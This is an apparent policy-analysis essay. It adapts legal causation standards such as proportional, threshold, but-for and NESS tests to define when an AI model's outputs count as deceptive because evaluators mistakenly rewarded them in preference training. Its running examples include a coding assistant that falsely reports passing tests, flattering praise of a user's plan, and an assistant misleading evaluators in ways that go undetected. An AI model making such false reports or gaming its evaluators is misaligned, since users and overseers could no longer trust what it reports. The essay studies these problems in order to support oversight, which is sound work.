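The zero isn't a flaw in the measure, because Shea and colleagues use the weights to work out what the signal means, here "high-quality male". The signal is therefore false when a low-quality male sends it. If the low-quality cases counted towards its meaning, it would mean "a male of either quality" and could never be false. The weights come in degrees, but Shea and colleagues define deception as all-or-nothing. It occurs when a false signal leads the receiver to act in a way that harms her and benefits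 the sender. If she refuses the low-quality male, he has only attempted to deceive her.

An inspector who used these weights as an error share would get zero for the cases she was looking for. Preference training adjusts the assistant and not the evaluator, so rewarding a false report reinforces it, however badly things turn out for the person who believed it. Shea and colleagues mention that one can also calculate separate weights for the sender and the receiver. For the males alone, leaving out the payoff lost by signalling, each state would get 0.5, which is closer to what an error share should capture.

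### How courts divide damages

Judges have sometimes used proportional rules without settling how causes combine. The best-known British example concerns mesothelioma, a fatal cancer caused by asbestos. The disease probably results from a single exposure, but if several employers exposed a worker, scientists can't tell which exposure caused it. In *Fairchild* (2002), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, allowed such workers to sue any of these employers without proving whose asbestos had caused the disease.

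*Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006), a later House of Lords decision, limited each employer's liability to its share of the risk. According to the Law Gazette's *Damages in an indivisible injury case*, the judges divided four to one on this point. Lord Hoffmann reasoned that chances can be divided even though the disease can't, just as someone who buys a whole book of raffle tickets has a larger chance of winning than someone who buys one. He thought it unfair to make an employer pay for the whole of a harm that it only may have caused.

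The difference could be large. One of the workers, Mr Patterson, had four employers who wrongfully exposed him to asbestos. Two were insolvent and accounted for 83.22% of the exposure period, and the other two split the rest about equally. Going by time alone, each solvent employer would owe about 8% of the damages instead of the full amount. According to CMS's *House of Lords judgment on proportionate damages for asbestos claims*, a law firm's note on the case, the Lords left the exact method to the High Court. Lord Hoffmann suggested using the length of exposure, adjusted for its intensity and the type of asbestos. A regulator could likewise adopt a rough but workable count of mistaken rewards.

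Under the *Barker* rule, victims bore the loss when an employer had gone out of business. As the UK Supreme Court later recounted, Parliament then intervened with section 3 of the *Compensation Act 2006*, which made each responsible employer liable for all the damage from mesothelioma. An employer could still claim contributions from the others. Section 3 doesn't cover lung cancer caused by asbestos, so liability for it remained proportional. For that reason, the claimant in *Heneghan v Manchester Dry Docks* (2016) could recover only part of the damages, according to the At Work Partnership.

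Courts in California and New York adopted a similar rule for DES, a drug that pregnant women took and that later injured their daughters. About 300 manufacturers had sold it over 24 years, and the daughters often couldn't prove whose product their mothers had taken. The courts divided liability among the manufacturers according to their shares of the national market.

Training is more like asbestosis than mesothelioma. Each period of exposure can make asbestosis worse, so courts hold each employer responsible for its own contribution. Rewards accumulate in much the same way, although their combined effect on behaviour isn't a simple sum.

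In the asbestos cases, an employer was liable only if it had breached a duty. Its share of the exposure, such as 8%, then determined how much it paid, not how negligent it had been.

### Fines, investigations and prohibitions

A regulator could use the error share in the same way, to set the fine after finding on other grounds that an output was deceptive. Without that separate finding, a proportional scale meant to keep penalties small for small error shares can still produce large fines when there are many outputs. Suppose an authority fines developers for each output in proportion to its error share. Ten million correct explanations at 5% would cost as much as 500,000 outputs at 100%, while ten thousand false test reports at 90% would cost as much as 9,000. The developer would pay over fifty times as much for the correct explanations as for the false reports.

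The scale is also useful for deciding what to investigate. An inspector with time to examine three behaviour types out of thirty could start with those with the highest error shares. If the ranking is wrong, she wastes some effort but doesn't label any behaviour deceptive by mistake. Since A ranks higher on one measure and B on another, she could examine any type that ranks high on either.

A red line, however, requires a yes-or-no answer. The parties to an agreement have to know whether a developer must withdraw its model, and withdrawal can't be scaled to the error share. If every error share above zero counts as a breach, the proportional standard is just the any-contribution standard with smaller fines. If small shares don't count, the drafter has added a fixed cut-off, and the scale only sets the penalty for shares above it.

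## Threshold standards: fixing a level of error that counts

A threshold standard gives the yes-or-no answer that a red line requires. Suppose an output counts as deceptive if more than 15% of the wins for its type of behaviour were mistaken. In the ledger, unhedged confidence (behaviour A) counts as deceptive because 21% of its wins were mistaken, while praise for the user's plan (behaviour B) is below the threshold at 11%.

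A 10% line would have condemned both behaviours and a 25% line neither, so the drafter needs a reason for choosing 15%.

### Four candidate cut-offs

The lowest plausible threshold would exclude only trivial amounts of error, such as anything up to 2%. The rationale is that the any-contribution standard wrongly counts mistakes too small to matter, which lawyers call *de minimis*. Under this threshold, a behaviour with one mistake in a thousand rewards would not count as deceptive. But the coding assistant's correct explanations of crashes, with an error share of 5%, would still count, and so would much of the behaviour that evaluators find hard to check.

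A drafter could instead require a *substantial* share. American courts have long used this word to distinguish causes that people associate with responsibility from the countless other events without which a harm wouldn't have happened. The word fits ordinary judgements about blame, but an inspector can't check a measured share against it until someone turns it into a number, as the 15% line tries to do.

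One argument for drawing the line at one half is that above it, mistakes did more to reinforce the behaviour than everything else combined. The legal scholar Adam Kolber (2021), in *Line Drawing in the Dark*, notes that some American jurisdictions draw a similar line in accident cases. There, an injured person who was partly at fault can recover damages only if the defendant's negligence caused more than half of the injury. Under a 50% line, the false test reports, at 90%, would count as deceptive, and the correct explanations would not. Behaviour A would not count either, even though correcting the evaluators' mistakes would cut its winning margin from 400 to 160.

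Under a relative cut-off, a behaviour would count as deceptive only if its error share were above the normal rate for comparable behaviour. Evaluators make mistakes about everything, so on this view an inspector can learn about a particular behaviour only from the excess.

### How Texas judges dealt with a cause that is everywhere

Asbestos raises much the same problem as evaluator error, because city dwellers constantly breathe in a little of it. In *Borg-Warner Corp. v. Flores* (Jefferson, 2007), the Texas Supreme Court ruled on the claim of Arturo Flores, a brake mechanic who said his work had given him asbestosis. From 1972 to 1975, Flores used Borg-Warner's brake pads on five to seven of the roughly 20 brake jobs he did each week. The pads were 7% to 28% asbestos by weight, and grinding them filled a small room with dust. His medical expert testified that every exposure contributes to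 asbestosis, and the jury assigned 37% of the causation to Borg-Warner.

The court threw out the verdict. If a single fibre could cause asbestosis, Jefferson reasoned, everyone would be at risk, so a claimant has to show exposure above some threshold. Flores had shown that he inhaled "some" asbestos, but not how much, or what portion of it came from Borg-Warner's pads. An influential federal test was based on whether exposure was frequent, regular and close by. Jefferson thought this necessary but not sufficient, because it involves no quantities. The court required evidence of the approximate dose from the defendant's product, though not a mathematically precise figure, and evidence that this dose was a substantial factor in the disease.

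Justice Willett (2014), in *Bostic v. Georgia-Pacific Corp*, extended the reasoning to mesothelioma, which much smaller doses can cause. Timothy Bostic had helped his father with drywall work from the age of five and died of mesothelioma in 2003. His family's experts testified that each and every exposure was a cause, and a jury awarded about $11.6 million. The court rejected that theory too and required the family to quantify the dose. If they had no direct proof of causation, they also had to show by reliable expert evidence that Georgia-Pacific's product had more than doubled Bostic's risk.

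Willett explained the doubling rule with a disease that affects 6 in 1,000 people who have never taken a certain drug. If 9 in 1,000 people who take the drug get the disease, the drug accounts for only three of those nine cases. If more than 12 in 1,000 get it, the drug accounts for more than half of the cases, so it probably caused any given one. Even doubling might not be enough if another source had multiplied the risk by 10,000, because the defendant's share would be tiny.

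Three justices of the Texas Supreme Court (2014) objected in dissent that the majority had confused the doubling rule with the idea of a substantial factor. The doubling rule concerns how sure a court can be about what caused one person's illness, whereas "substantial" describes how much something contributed. A drafter could easily make a similar mistake by choosing a 50% line because civil courts decide cases on the balance of probabilities, which is a degree of proof rather than an amount of error. An inspector might be 99% sure that an error share is 15%, or only 60% sure that it is 90%.

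The Texas decisions still offer a sensible minimum. An inspector who presents a handful of mistaken rewards has shown only "some" exposure. To meet the minimum, she would also have to estimate how many there were in total and compare them with the behaviour's other rewards.

### Three complaints a developer could make

A developer whose behaviour type is measured at 15.1% could complain that the threshold might as well be 16%, that the behaviour would have passed under a different measure, or that a rival at 14.9% passed despite doing practically the same thing.

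A threshold could usually have been set at a different level. According to Streetsblog's *Success of Drunk Driving Laws Is Limited If Drivers Have No Alternatives* (2021), the blood-alcohol limit for drivers is zero in the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia and 0.02 in Sweden and Norway, while Scotland allowed more than 0.05 until it changed its law. Each legislature can still defend its limit by what it expects the limit to achieve. Kolber makes this point with a row of 100 women arranged by height. Nobody can sensibly say which of them count as tall without knowing whether they need to reach a high shelf or play professional basketball.

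Kolber therefore wants people who draw lines to know what consequences crossing them will have. If a drafter copies a 15% line from a rule that requires a warning label into one that requires withdrawal, the original reason for the number no longer applies. Even a careful drafter currently has little evidence for choosing a line, because existing studies of evaluators' mistakes don't measure error shares by behaviour type. Nobody can say how many useful behaviours a 15% line would forbid, or how many harmful ones a 30% line would allow.

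The choice of error measure can matter more than the cut-off. The three error shares calculated from the ledger can lead to different verdicts at the same cut-off.

| Cut-off | Mistaken wins as a share of wins | Margin lost on removal | Margin lost on correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 2% | A and B | A and B | A and B |
| More than 15% | A only | A and B | A and B |
| More than half | Neither | B only | A and B |

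*Behaviours in the ledger that each cut-off would condemn.*

With a threshold of one half, the rule would count neither behaviour, only B, or both as deceptive, depending on the measure. The rule's purpose can help the drafter choose a measure. The share of mistaken wins suits a rule meant to make developers use more careful evaluators, while the change in the margin is a better fit for one meant to stop misleading behaviour from becoming common.

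Kolber (2016), in *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law*, examines the unequal treatment of near-identical cases, using a distinction he introduced in *Smooth and Bumpy Laws* (2014). A law is *smooth* if a gradual change in what someone did produces a gradual change in the legal result. It is *bumpy* if a gradual change sometimes makes no difference and sometimes a dramatic one. In Arkansas, for example, someone who sells drugs within 1,000 feet of a school may face ten extra years in prison. The extra penalty is the same at 100 feet as at 900 feet, but it disappears at 1,001 feet.

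Adding more thresholds makes each jump smaller but doesn't remove it. The forum post *Brackets are a bad way to regulate* gives the example of American federal sentences for cocaine, which have no mandatory minimum below 500 grams, a five-year minimum from 500 grams and a ten-year minimum from 5 kilograms. A regulator could similarly require a warning at 15%, a fine at 25% and withdrawal at 50%, but a developer at 50.1% would still lose its product while one at 49.9% would keep it.

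A better solution for fines is to increase them with the amount by which a developer exceeds the threshold. Kolber contrasts a flat $100 speeding fine with one of $10 for each mile per hour over the limit, under which a driver just over the limit pays very little. A regulator could charge £50,000 for each percentage point above 15%, so that the developer at 15.1% would pay £5,000 and its rival nothing. If the drafter had set the threshold half a point too low, that mistake would cost a developer at most £25,000. This doesn't help with a red line, because withdrawal can't be scaled in the same way.

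### Why speed and alcohol limits are easier to accept

Traffic law has many bumpy lines, and most people put up with them. A speed limit of 60 miles per hour permits driving at 59 on an icy road, which is dangerous, but police can enforce the limit without deciding what speed was safe. Kolber accepts that bumpiness may be worthwhile if it makes cases easier to decide, limits officials' discretion or gives people adequate notice.

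Drink-driving law shows how much an inexpensive measurement that people agree on can help. Ross's *The Law and Drunk Driving* discusses Scandinavian-type laws, which define the offence by the alcohol in a driver's blood instead of by impaired behaviour. Impairment makes a drunk driver dangerous, but witnesses can disagree about it, whereas two laboratories testing the same blood should get nearly the same number.

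The error share is more like impairment than like blood alcohol. To measure it, an inspector has to choose a behaviour type and pay experts to re-judge old comparisons, and another inspector could reasonably reach a different figure. An authority could look for a cheaper proxy, such as giving every developer's evaluators the same 500 comparisons with known answers and recording how often they prefer a false claim. This would test the evaluators rather than any particular behaviour, so the authority would first have to show that poor scores go with high error shares, just as high blood alcohol goes with bad driving.

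Advance notice is easier to arrange, since the authority can publish the threshold and how it is measured. Drivers can also check their speed and slow down. A developer has no instrument that shows evaluator error, but it can re-judge a sample of evaluators' choices before training on them. This costs money, but it gives the developer a chance to correct mistakes before they affect the assistant.

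Telling developers the threshold also has a drawback. *Differentiation through Legal Uncertainty*, a paper in the *Journal of Legal Studies*, argues that people who know the standard bunch inefficiently at the line. A developer that could cheaply reduce its error share to 3% would have no legal reason to go much below 15%. Keeping the number vague might encourage some developers to do better, but it would be unfair to threaten withdrawal without telling them what they must avoid.

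### When the measurement straddles the line

Suppose an inspector re-judges a random 200 of a behaviour type's wins and finds that 43 were mistaken. Her estimate is 21.5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 16% to 27%. The interval includes both 20% and 25%, so she can't confidently say whether the behaviour is above or below either threshold. To distinguish 21.5% from 20%, she would need to re-judge about 2,900 wins, four times as many as behaviour A has in the whole ledger.

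The inspector could eliminate sampling error by having all 700 of A's wins re-judged, but the re-judges would still make mistakes. If they flag 21.5% of the wins and catch 80% of the mistaken ones, the true share of mistaken wins depends on how often they wrongly flag sound wins. It is about 16% if they wrongly flag 10% of sound wins, and 25% if they wrongly flag 2%. The verdict could therefore depend on a false-alarm rate that she knows only roughly.

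One precaution is to call a behaviour deceptive only if the whole interval lies above the threshold. Police can be similarly lenient. *Introduce a Speed Maximum*, by jefftk, gives the example of a 55 zone where driving at 58 carries a low fine that officers never issue. With a 15% threshold and a sample of 200, the inspector would need to find about 40 mistaken wins, or 20%. With a sample of 1,000, about 17% would be enough. The effective threshold would therefore depend on the inspector's budget, and a developer that kept few records would benefit from the small sample.

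The burden of proof can decide cases too. If the inspector finds 22 mistaken wins in a sample of 200 for behaviour B, her interval runs from about 7% to 16%. Because the interval includes 15%, the authority could not prove that the share was above 15%, nor could the developer prove that it was below, so whichever side had the burden of proof would lose.

### Measuring against the normal rate

A relative cut-off takes into account how common mistakes are. Suppose an authority condemns a behaviour type if its share of mistaken wins is more than twice the industry average for comparable behaviours. If the average is 10%, A fails with a share of 21% and B passes with 11%. If the same re-judges handle every developer's comparisons, a tendency to flag too many or too few mistakes also does less harm, because it affects the average too.

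The average includes faults that every developer shares. Suppose evaluators across the industry see only an assistant's final message, and so believe nearly every false report that the tests passed. If the authority compares one assistant's false reports with those of other assistants, an error share of 90% would be normal. Twice that is 180%, so no developer could exceed the threshold, and the clearest case of deception would be lawful because it was common across the industry.

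The threshold can also move while a developer's own behaviour stays the same. If rival developers switch to cheaper evaluators and the average error rises from 10% to 11%, the threshold rises to 22% and A becomes lawful. If the rivals improve until the average is 5%, the threshold falls to 10% and B fails. Since each improvement tightens the threshold for everyone, developers as a group would face less legal risk if nobody improved.

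California has had a similar problem with speed limits. Streetsblog's *Open Letter* (2021) describes the state's "85th percentile rule", which sets limits according to how fast drivers already go, so widespread speeding can push the limit up. Such a rule also takes work to keep up to date. *Changing This Law Could Reduce Traffic Deaths* (Rojc, 2016) relays an account that Los Angeles police couldn't enforce posted limits on 75% of the city's streets because of the legally required speed surveys. An authority with a relative cut-off would have to keep surveying the industry's error rates and defend its latest survey whenever a developer challenged it.

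The experts in *Bostic* in effect applied a relative cut-off. They treated every exposure above the background level as a cause of disease but ignored the background itself, which varied considerably from place to place. Willett pointed out that this implied a background dose of 20 doesn't cause cancer, while a background dose of 5 plus a defendant's dose of 2 does. Likewise, if any excess over the normal rate made a behaviour deceptive, a behaviour with an error share of 20% would pass where 20% was normal, but one with an error share of 7% would fail where 5% was normal.

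A drafter could avoid these results by comparing developers with a fixed benchmark instead of with one another. The authority could ask well-informed evaluators, with plenty of time and access to the assistant's logs, to judge a standard set of comparisons, and use their error rate as the benchmark. A blind spot shared by the whole industry would then count against every developer. But if the benchmark is 5% and the authority condemns any error rate above twice that, it has adopted a 10% line and must defend it like any other fixed number.

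## But-for standards: asking what training would have produced without the mistakes

Under a but-for standard, an output is deceptive if training would not have reinforced the behaviour without the mistaken rewards. This standard doesn't need a set percentage of error, because the line falls where the mistakes change the result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, the but-for test is by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in both accident law and criminal law. It appeals to people because they care whether an act changed the outcome.

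### Three things the standard could ask

Mistaken rewards can make a difference to a type of behaviour, to its frequency, or to a single output. A drafter therefore has to choose between three questions:

- Would training still have reinforced this type of behaviour?
- Would the assistant still show it as often?
- Would this particular output still have appeared?

The ledger's two behaviours, unhedged confidence (A) and praise for the user's plan (B), show how much the choice matters. Suppose the assistant showed each behaviour in half of its answers before preference training, and that training changed each behaviour's frequency to the share of comparisons it won.

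| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency before training | 50% | 50% |
| Frequency after training on the recorded choices | 70% | 55% |
| Frequency after training on the corrected choices | 58% | 49% |
| Would training still have reinforced it? | Yes | No |
| Would it be as frequent? | No | No |
| Chance that a given output depended on the mistakes | 17% | 11% |

A but-for rule based on reinforcement counts only B as deceptive, while one based on frequency counts both A and B. Almost any behaviour that gained from mistakes would be at least slightly rarer without them, so the frequency rule gives nearly the same results as the any-contribution standard. The commentary to the Model Penal Code, a model criminal statute for American states, uses a similar test of whether a harm would have happened exactly as it did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that if we describe effects finely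 enough, everything seems to cause everything else. A drafter could ignore small changes in frequency, but would then have to choose a threshold.

The question about a single output has only a probable answer, because a language model generates text partly at random. Assuming that correcting the mistakes never adds behaviour A to an answer that lacked it, 58 of every 70 outputs that show A would have shown it without the mistakes and 12 would not, but nobody can tell which 12. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, an influential summary of American accident law, describes the same limit in studies of disease, where comparing exposed and unexposed groups doesn't reveal which members of the exposed group fell ill because of the exposure. Under the doubling rule from the Texas asbestos cases, an authority couldn't show that any output of A or B probably depended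 on the mistakes, because the mistakes were far from doubling either behaviour's frequency.

The most practical question for a red line is whether training would still have reinforced the behaviour without the evaluators' mistakes. This question has one answer for a whole type of behaviour, and the mistakes can have a small effect on training without the behaviour crossing the line.

### A test of how close the result was

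With a corrected evaluator, A would still win, 580 to 420, so it is not deceptive under this standard, even though 21% of its original wins were mistaken. B would lose, 490 to 510, so it counts as deceptive, even though only 11% of its original wins were mistaken.

The size of each lead explains this. Correcting a mistaken win cuts the lead by two. A led by 400, so it could have kept its majority with up to 199 net mistakes in its favour (mistakes for it minus mistakes against it), and it had 120. B led by 100, so the limit was 49, and it had 60. A behaviour that won by 950 to 50 could have 440 mistaken wins, or 46% of its wins, and still pass by 510 to 490 after they were corrected.

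Justice Scalia used baseball to explain this feature in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Burrage v. United States* (2014). Suppose the first batter of a game hits a home run. If his team wins 1 to 0, everyone would agree that the victory resulted from the home run. If it wins 5 to 2, nobody would say so. The batter did the same thing in both games, but his team needed the run only in the first.

For some purposes this is the right thing to measure. Accurate evaluators would have discouraged B but still encouraged A, so only B's reinforcement depended on evaluator error. The standard also gives sensible results for the coding assistant, if each output's only comparisons were the hundred rewarded ones described earlier. Without the errors, the false test report would have won 10 comparisons instead of 100, so it fails. The correct explanation would still have won 95, so it passes.

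But a rule meant to reduce misleading behaviour should put A first. Correcting the evaluators' mistakes would make A rarer by 12 percentage points and B by only 6, yet the standard flags only B. A developer could also get a behaviour to pass without correcting any mistakes. For B, it could add 100 comparisons in which the user's plan really is good and the answer with praise deserves to win. B's record would become 650 to 450, and correcting the 60 mistakes would still leave it ahead, 590 to 510.

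### What to put in place of a mistake

The inspector has to imagine something in place of a mistake to work out what would have happened without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a defendant who negligently destroys a life preserver on a ship, and a sailor who later drowns for lack of one. We have to remove the defendant's act, but "what are we to replace it with?" The life preserver might have hung safely on its hook, or heavy seas might have destroyed it first.

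The same choice decides the verdict on B.

| What replaces each of B's 60 mistaken wins | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator picks the other answer | 490 to 510 | Condemned |
| Nothing, because the inspector deletes the comparison | 490 to 450 | Cleared |
| A new comparison, which B wins as often as it won the sound ones | 521 to 479 | Cleared |

A developer will prefer deletion and can reasonably defend it, since deletion does less damage when the list of mistakes is unreliable. That is a reason to be cautious about the evidence, but it doesn't show that deletion accurately represents training without the mistakes.

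Accident law offers some help. In one case, a speeding train happened to reach a spot just as a tree fell there. Some lawyers would ask whether the speeding, which made the driving negligent, was necessary for the accident, rather than whether the tree would have hit the train if the driver hadn't driven at all. Deleting a comparison is like removing the driving. The evaluator's false belief made the reward mistaken, so the inspector should remove the belief and keep the comparison. A corrected evaluator looking at the same two answers would have picked the other one, which gives 490 to 510.

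Even then, the drafter has to specify what the evaluator believes instead. In the earlier example, the evaluator valued a true test report at 10 points, an honest admission at 4 and a false report at 1. Suppose that instead of believing the report, she thinks it is equally likely to be true or false. She then values it at 5.5 points and still prefers it to the admission. If she knows that no tests ran, she values it at 1 point and chooses the admission. A developer could argue that an open-minded evaluator would have given the same reward. To prevent this, the rule should require that the corrected evaluator know the truth.

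A ledger also can't show how correcting early choices would have changed the comparisons that evaluators saw in later rounds of training, but retraining the assistant can.

### Why mistakes have to be grouped

Correcting one of B's mistakes leaves B ahead by 549 to 451. An inspector who tested each of the 60 mistakes separately would get the same answer every time and conclude that none of them mattered. In a dataset with thousands of comparisons, almost no single reward is a but-for cause of what training produces.

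The government faced a similar difficulty in *Burrage*. Joshua Banka died after a binge that included heroin, oxycodone and two sedatives. Marcus Burrage had sold him only the heroin. Two medical experts testified that the heroin contributed to the death, but neither could say whether Banka would have lived without it. The government argued that the heroin only had to contribute to a combined intoxication that was itself a but-for cause of death. The Court rejected this argument and considered the heroin on its own.

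That seems fair to someone who supplied one drug out of four. But a developer collected or bought all the choices it trained on, so it can hardly object if the inspector corrects all the mistakes together.

The mistakes might still be divided into groups. Suppose one contractor's evaluators made 35 of B's mistakes and another's made 25. B stays ahead by 515 to 485 if only the larger set is corrected, and by 525 to 475 if only the smaller set is. A rule that examined each contractor separately would therefore pass B both times, even though correcting both sets would put B behind by 510 to 490. Dividing the mistakes by the kind of false belief could have the same effect.

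The group should probably include mistakes about more than one behaviour type, because mistakes about confident tax advice can also raise the scores of confident medical advice. An inspector could correct every known mistake in the dataset, retrain the assistant once, and check the result for every behaviour type, which would avoid a separate training run for each. But a developer would learn only that its evaluators' mistakes had produced some behaviour, and would have to investigate further to find out which mistakes to fix.

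### When either reason would have been enough

Suppose an evaluator reads a fluent answer that flatters the user's plan. She wrongly takes the fluency as a sign of careful research, and the flattery as an honest assessment. Either belief would have been enough to win her vote. If the inspector corrects only one of these beliefs, the answer still wins because of the other, so by the but-for test neither belief caused the reward.

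Correcting both beliefs together solves this case, but not one in which the other reason is sound. Suppose the evaluator believes the empty praise but also likes the answer's clear account of the plan's risks, which is a good reason to choose it. Again, either would have been enough for her to choose the answer. When the inspector tells her that the praise was empty, she makes the same choice, so the sorting procedure described earlier doesn't record the reward as mistaken. An assistant could mislead its evaluators in this way hundreds of times and have an error share of zero.

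In the classic legal example, a railway company's fire joined another fire, and together they burned the claimant's property. Either fire alone would have done all the damage, so the company's fire wasn't a but-for cause. The court held the company liable anyway. *Judicial Opinions* (Petrie-Flom Center, 2022) recounts that for generations the case has stood for the rule that someone can be liable for one of several sufficient causes.

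Under the ordinary test in section 26 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, conduct is a factual cause of harm if the harm would not have occurred without it. Section 27 adds a separate exception for multiple acts that would each have been enough to cause the harm. Sebok (2024) reads section 27 as firmly endorsing the result in the case of the two fires. Earlier editions had relied on the looser "substantial factor" standard, but Garmisa (2021) reports that the 2010 edition dropped it. The highest court in Massachusetts found the reasons for dropping it persuasive and adopted the but-for test for most cases, including those with several alleged causes.

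When a defendant's act and a natural event such as an avalanche were each sufficient to cause the harm, courts almost always hold the defendant liable, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. By analogy, a developer couldn't excuse an evaluator's false belief by pointing to a sound reason that would have led to the same reward.

Behaviour A looks like a case of two fires. Without the mistaken comparisons, it wins by 550 to 270, and the mistaken comparisons alone favour it by 150 to 30. Either set would have reinforced it, so a rule modelled on section 27 would count the mistakes as a cause. But the same reasoning applies to nearly every behaviour, because a single mistaken win, taken alone, favours a behaviour by 1 to 0. One mistaken reward can be enough only because the rule doesn't specify how much reinforcement counts, whereas a fire must be able to burn down the house by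 itself.

The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a more general solution in 1985, building on work by H.L.A. Hart, Tony Honoré and J.L. Mackie. His NESS test treats something as a cause if it is a *necessary element of a sufficient set* of conditions. Either fire, together with dry timber and oxygen, is sufficient to burn the house. Without that fire, the set is no longer sufficient, so each fire is a cause. Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, report that most scholars consider Wright's account an improvement on Hart and Honoré's.

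The NESS test also handles mistakes that are too small to matter individually. A behaviour needs 501 wins for a majority of 1,000 comparisons. One of A's mistaken wins and any 500 of its other wins are together sufficient for a majority, but without the mistaken win they only produce a tie, so the mistaken win is a cause of A's majority. By the same reasoning, a single mistaken win is a cause of the majority even when a behaviour wins by 950 to 50. The NESS test therefore resolves both difficulties with the but-for standard, but makes it equivalent to the any-contribution standard.

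Courts disagree on how to treat such small causes. Suppose two attackers stab a victim at the same moment, and only one of the wounds is fatal by itself. Courts consistently hold the attacker who inflicted that wound responsible for the death, but they disagree about the other attacker. A drafter who adopted the NESS test and wanted to excuse trivial contributions would still need a threshold to define "trivial".

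### Mixed motives and the burden of proof

American employment law has dealt with decisions made for both proper and improper reasons. In 1982, Ann Hopkins, a senior manager at the accounting firm Price Waterhouse, was the only woman among 88 candidates for partnership. She had helped win a $25 million government contract. The firm put her candidacy on hold, and its partners later declined to propose her again. The trial judge found that the firm had genuine concerns about how she treated staff, but also that stereotypes about women had influenced some partners' comments. One partner advised her to "walk more femininely, talk more femininely, dress more femininely."

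The law forbade employers to act "because of" a person's sex. The firm argued that Hopkins had to prove that the decision would have been different without the discrimination, which is a but-for standard. Hopkins argued that an employer broke the law if sex played any part in its decision, which is an any-contribution standard.

In *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), four U.S. Supreme Court justices took a middle position. Hopkins had to prove that her sex played a part in the firm's decision. The firm could then avoid liability by proving that a legitimate reason alone would probably have led it to the same decision. Lawyers call this the *same-decision defence*.

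Justice Brennan, who wrote for four justices, denied that "because of" meant but-for causation. He gave the example of an object moved by two forces, either of which could have moved it alone. A but-for test implies that neither force caused the movement, which he thought couldn't be right. Justice O'Connor agreed that the firm should bear the burden of proof in this case, but thought the law did require but-for causation. She would have shifted the burden only after direct evidence that the decision-makers had relied substantially on the improper reason, since an employer that does so has itself created the uncertainty.

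Congress later amended this law to drop but-for causation, but the U.S. Supreme Court has required it under other laws. In *Gross v. FBL Financial Services, Inc.* (2009), the Court held that an employee who alleges age discrimination must prove that age was a but-for cause. The burden doesn't shift to the employer, even if the employee shows that age was one of the employer's motives. In *Burrage*, the prosecution had to prove causation beyond a reasonable doubt. The dealer faced at least 20 years in prison if death "results from" the drug, and the Court gave those words their usual but-for meaning, noting that Congress could have called for a "contributing" factor instead. The Court didn't decide what should happen if a drug would have been enough to kill by itself, since nobody had shown that the heroin was.

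The selection-history test also contains the word "because", which an American federal court would probably presume to mean but-for causation. A drafter who wanted any other standard would have to state it explicitly.

The burden of proof could easily decide the case of behaviour B, which passes if re-judges were wrong about 11 of its 60 mistakes. Suppose the evidence on those 11 is evenly balanced. Under the *Price Waterhouse* approach, the developer would lose because it couldn't prove that training would have reinforced B anyway. Under *Gross*, the inspector would lose because she couldn't prove that training wouldn't have reinforced B. Under the criminal standard, she would lose even if the evidence leaned somewhat in her favour.

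A good argument for placing the burden of proof on the developer is that it holds the training data and can retrain the model. But mistaken rewards play some part in almost every behaviour, so the inspector could shift the burden almost automatically, and the developer would have to defend almost everything its assistant does. O'Connor's requirement of substantial reliance would prevent this, though someone would have to decide what counts as substantial.

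A stricter test may also change less in practice than its wording suggests. Five years after *Burrage*, Weinstein (2019) argued that the but-for requirement had changed the scope of the drug penalty little, if at all.

### A counterfactual definition of intention

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, use a different kind of counterfactual to identify an AI system's intentions. They ask what the system would do if the outcome in question were guaranteed. The selection-history test avoids having to identify intentions.

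Under one simple definition, an agent intends to cause an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent, were it also guaranteed to cause that outcome. Alice waters her plants, and they grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she intends them to grow. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would still want to start the fire if the car were certain to burn anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy it, even though he knew the fire would.

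If the user were certain to believe that the tests had passed, whatever the coding assistant said, the assistant might do just as well by admitting that it ran no tests. In that case, under this definition, it made the false report in order to produce that belief.

Ward and colleagues also had to deal with reasons that work only in combination. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and no single benefit would have been enough. They look for a set of outcomes that together would make the alternative just as good, and require that no smaller part of the set would do. The set includes all three benefits but not the charity's newsletter, which Alice also receives, because the set works without it.

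An inspector could borrow this idea to group mistaken rewards. B loses its majority if she corrects any 50 of its 60 mistakes, but not if she corrects fewer. Each of the 60 belongs to at least one such group of 50, so she can say that each contributed to the result. A has no such group, because it would still lead by 550 to 450 if she corrected all 150 of its mistaken wins. Unlike the NESS test, this method lets her identify individual mistakes as contributing causes without condemning A.

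A but-for standard doesn't solve the problem of two sufficient reasons, and neither does Ward and colleagues' definition of intention. They prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome according to the agent's own model of the world. Their proof relies on a but-for condition. If the user would have believed that the tests passed whatever the assistant wrote, then under their definition the assistant didn't intentionally cause the belief.

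Researchers can't easily read an AI system's model of the world, so Ward and colleagues offer a second version that depends only on behaviour. They guarantee an outcome and see whether the system acts differently. GPT-4 told a user who feared a heart attack to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 advised him to chew an aspirin. Ward and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 intended its first answer to get him an ambulance.

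The method can also mislead. GPT-4 translated a French text that explained how to make the explosive C-4. When the user added that he already knew how to make it, GPT-4 refused. Read naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 had translated the text to teach him, but more likely the added sentence made the request look more dangerous.

This method and a but-for test of training can give different results, because this method examines the assistant's current behaviour and the but-for test examines its past training. Mistaken rewards may have created a habit of false reporting that the assistant now follows regardless of what the user believes. Under the but-for standard, the habit would count as deceptive, but the behavioural test would detect no intention behind it. To check for intention, an inspector could tell the assistant that another program has already assured the user that the tests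 passed. If the assistant then admits that it ran none, she has some evidence that it makes false reports to create that belief. She would have to word the message carefully, because the assistant might also change its report if it took the message as proof that the tests had passed.

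## Adding conditions beyond the amount of mistaken reward

The standards so far separate the coding assistant's correct explanations from its false test reports by how much evaluators' mistakes contributed to each. Some people in online discussions of AI safety argue that no amount of evaluator error can define deception, because deceiving someone differs in kind from saying something that happens to mislead.

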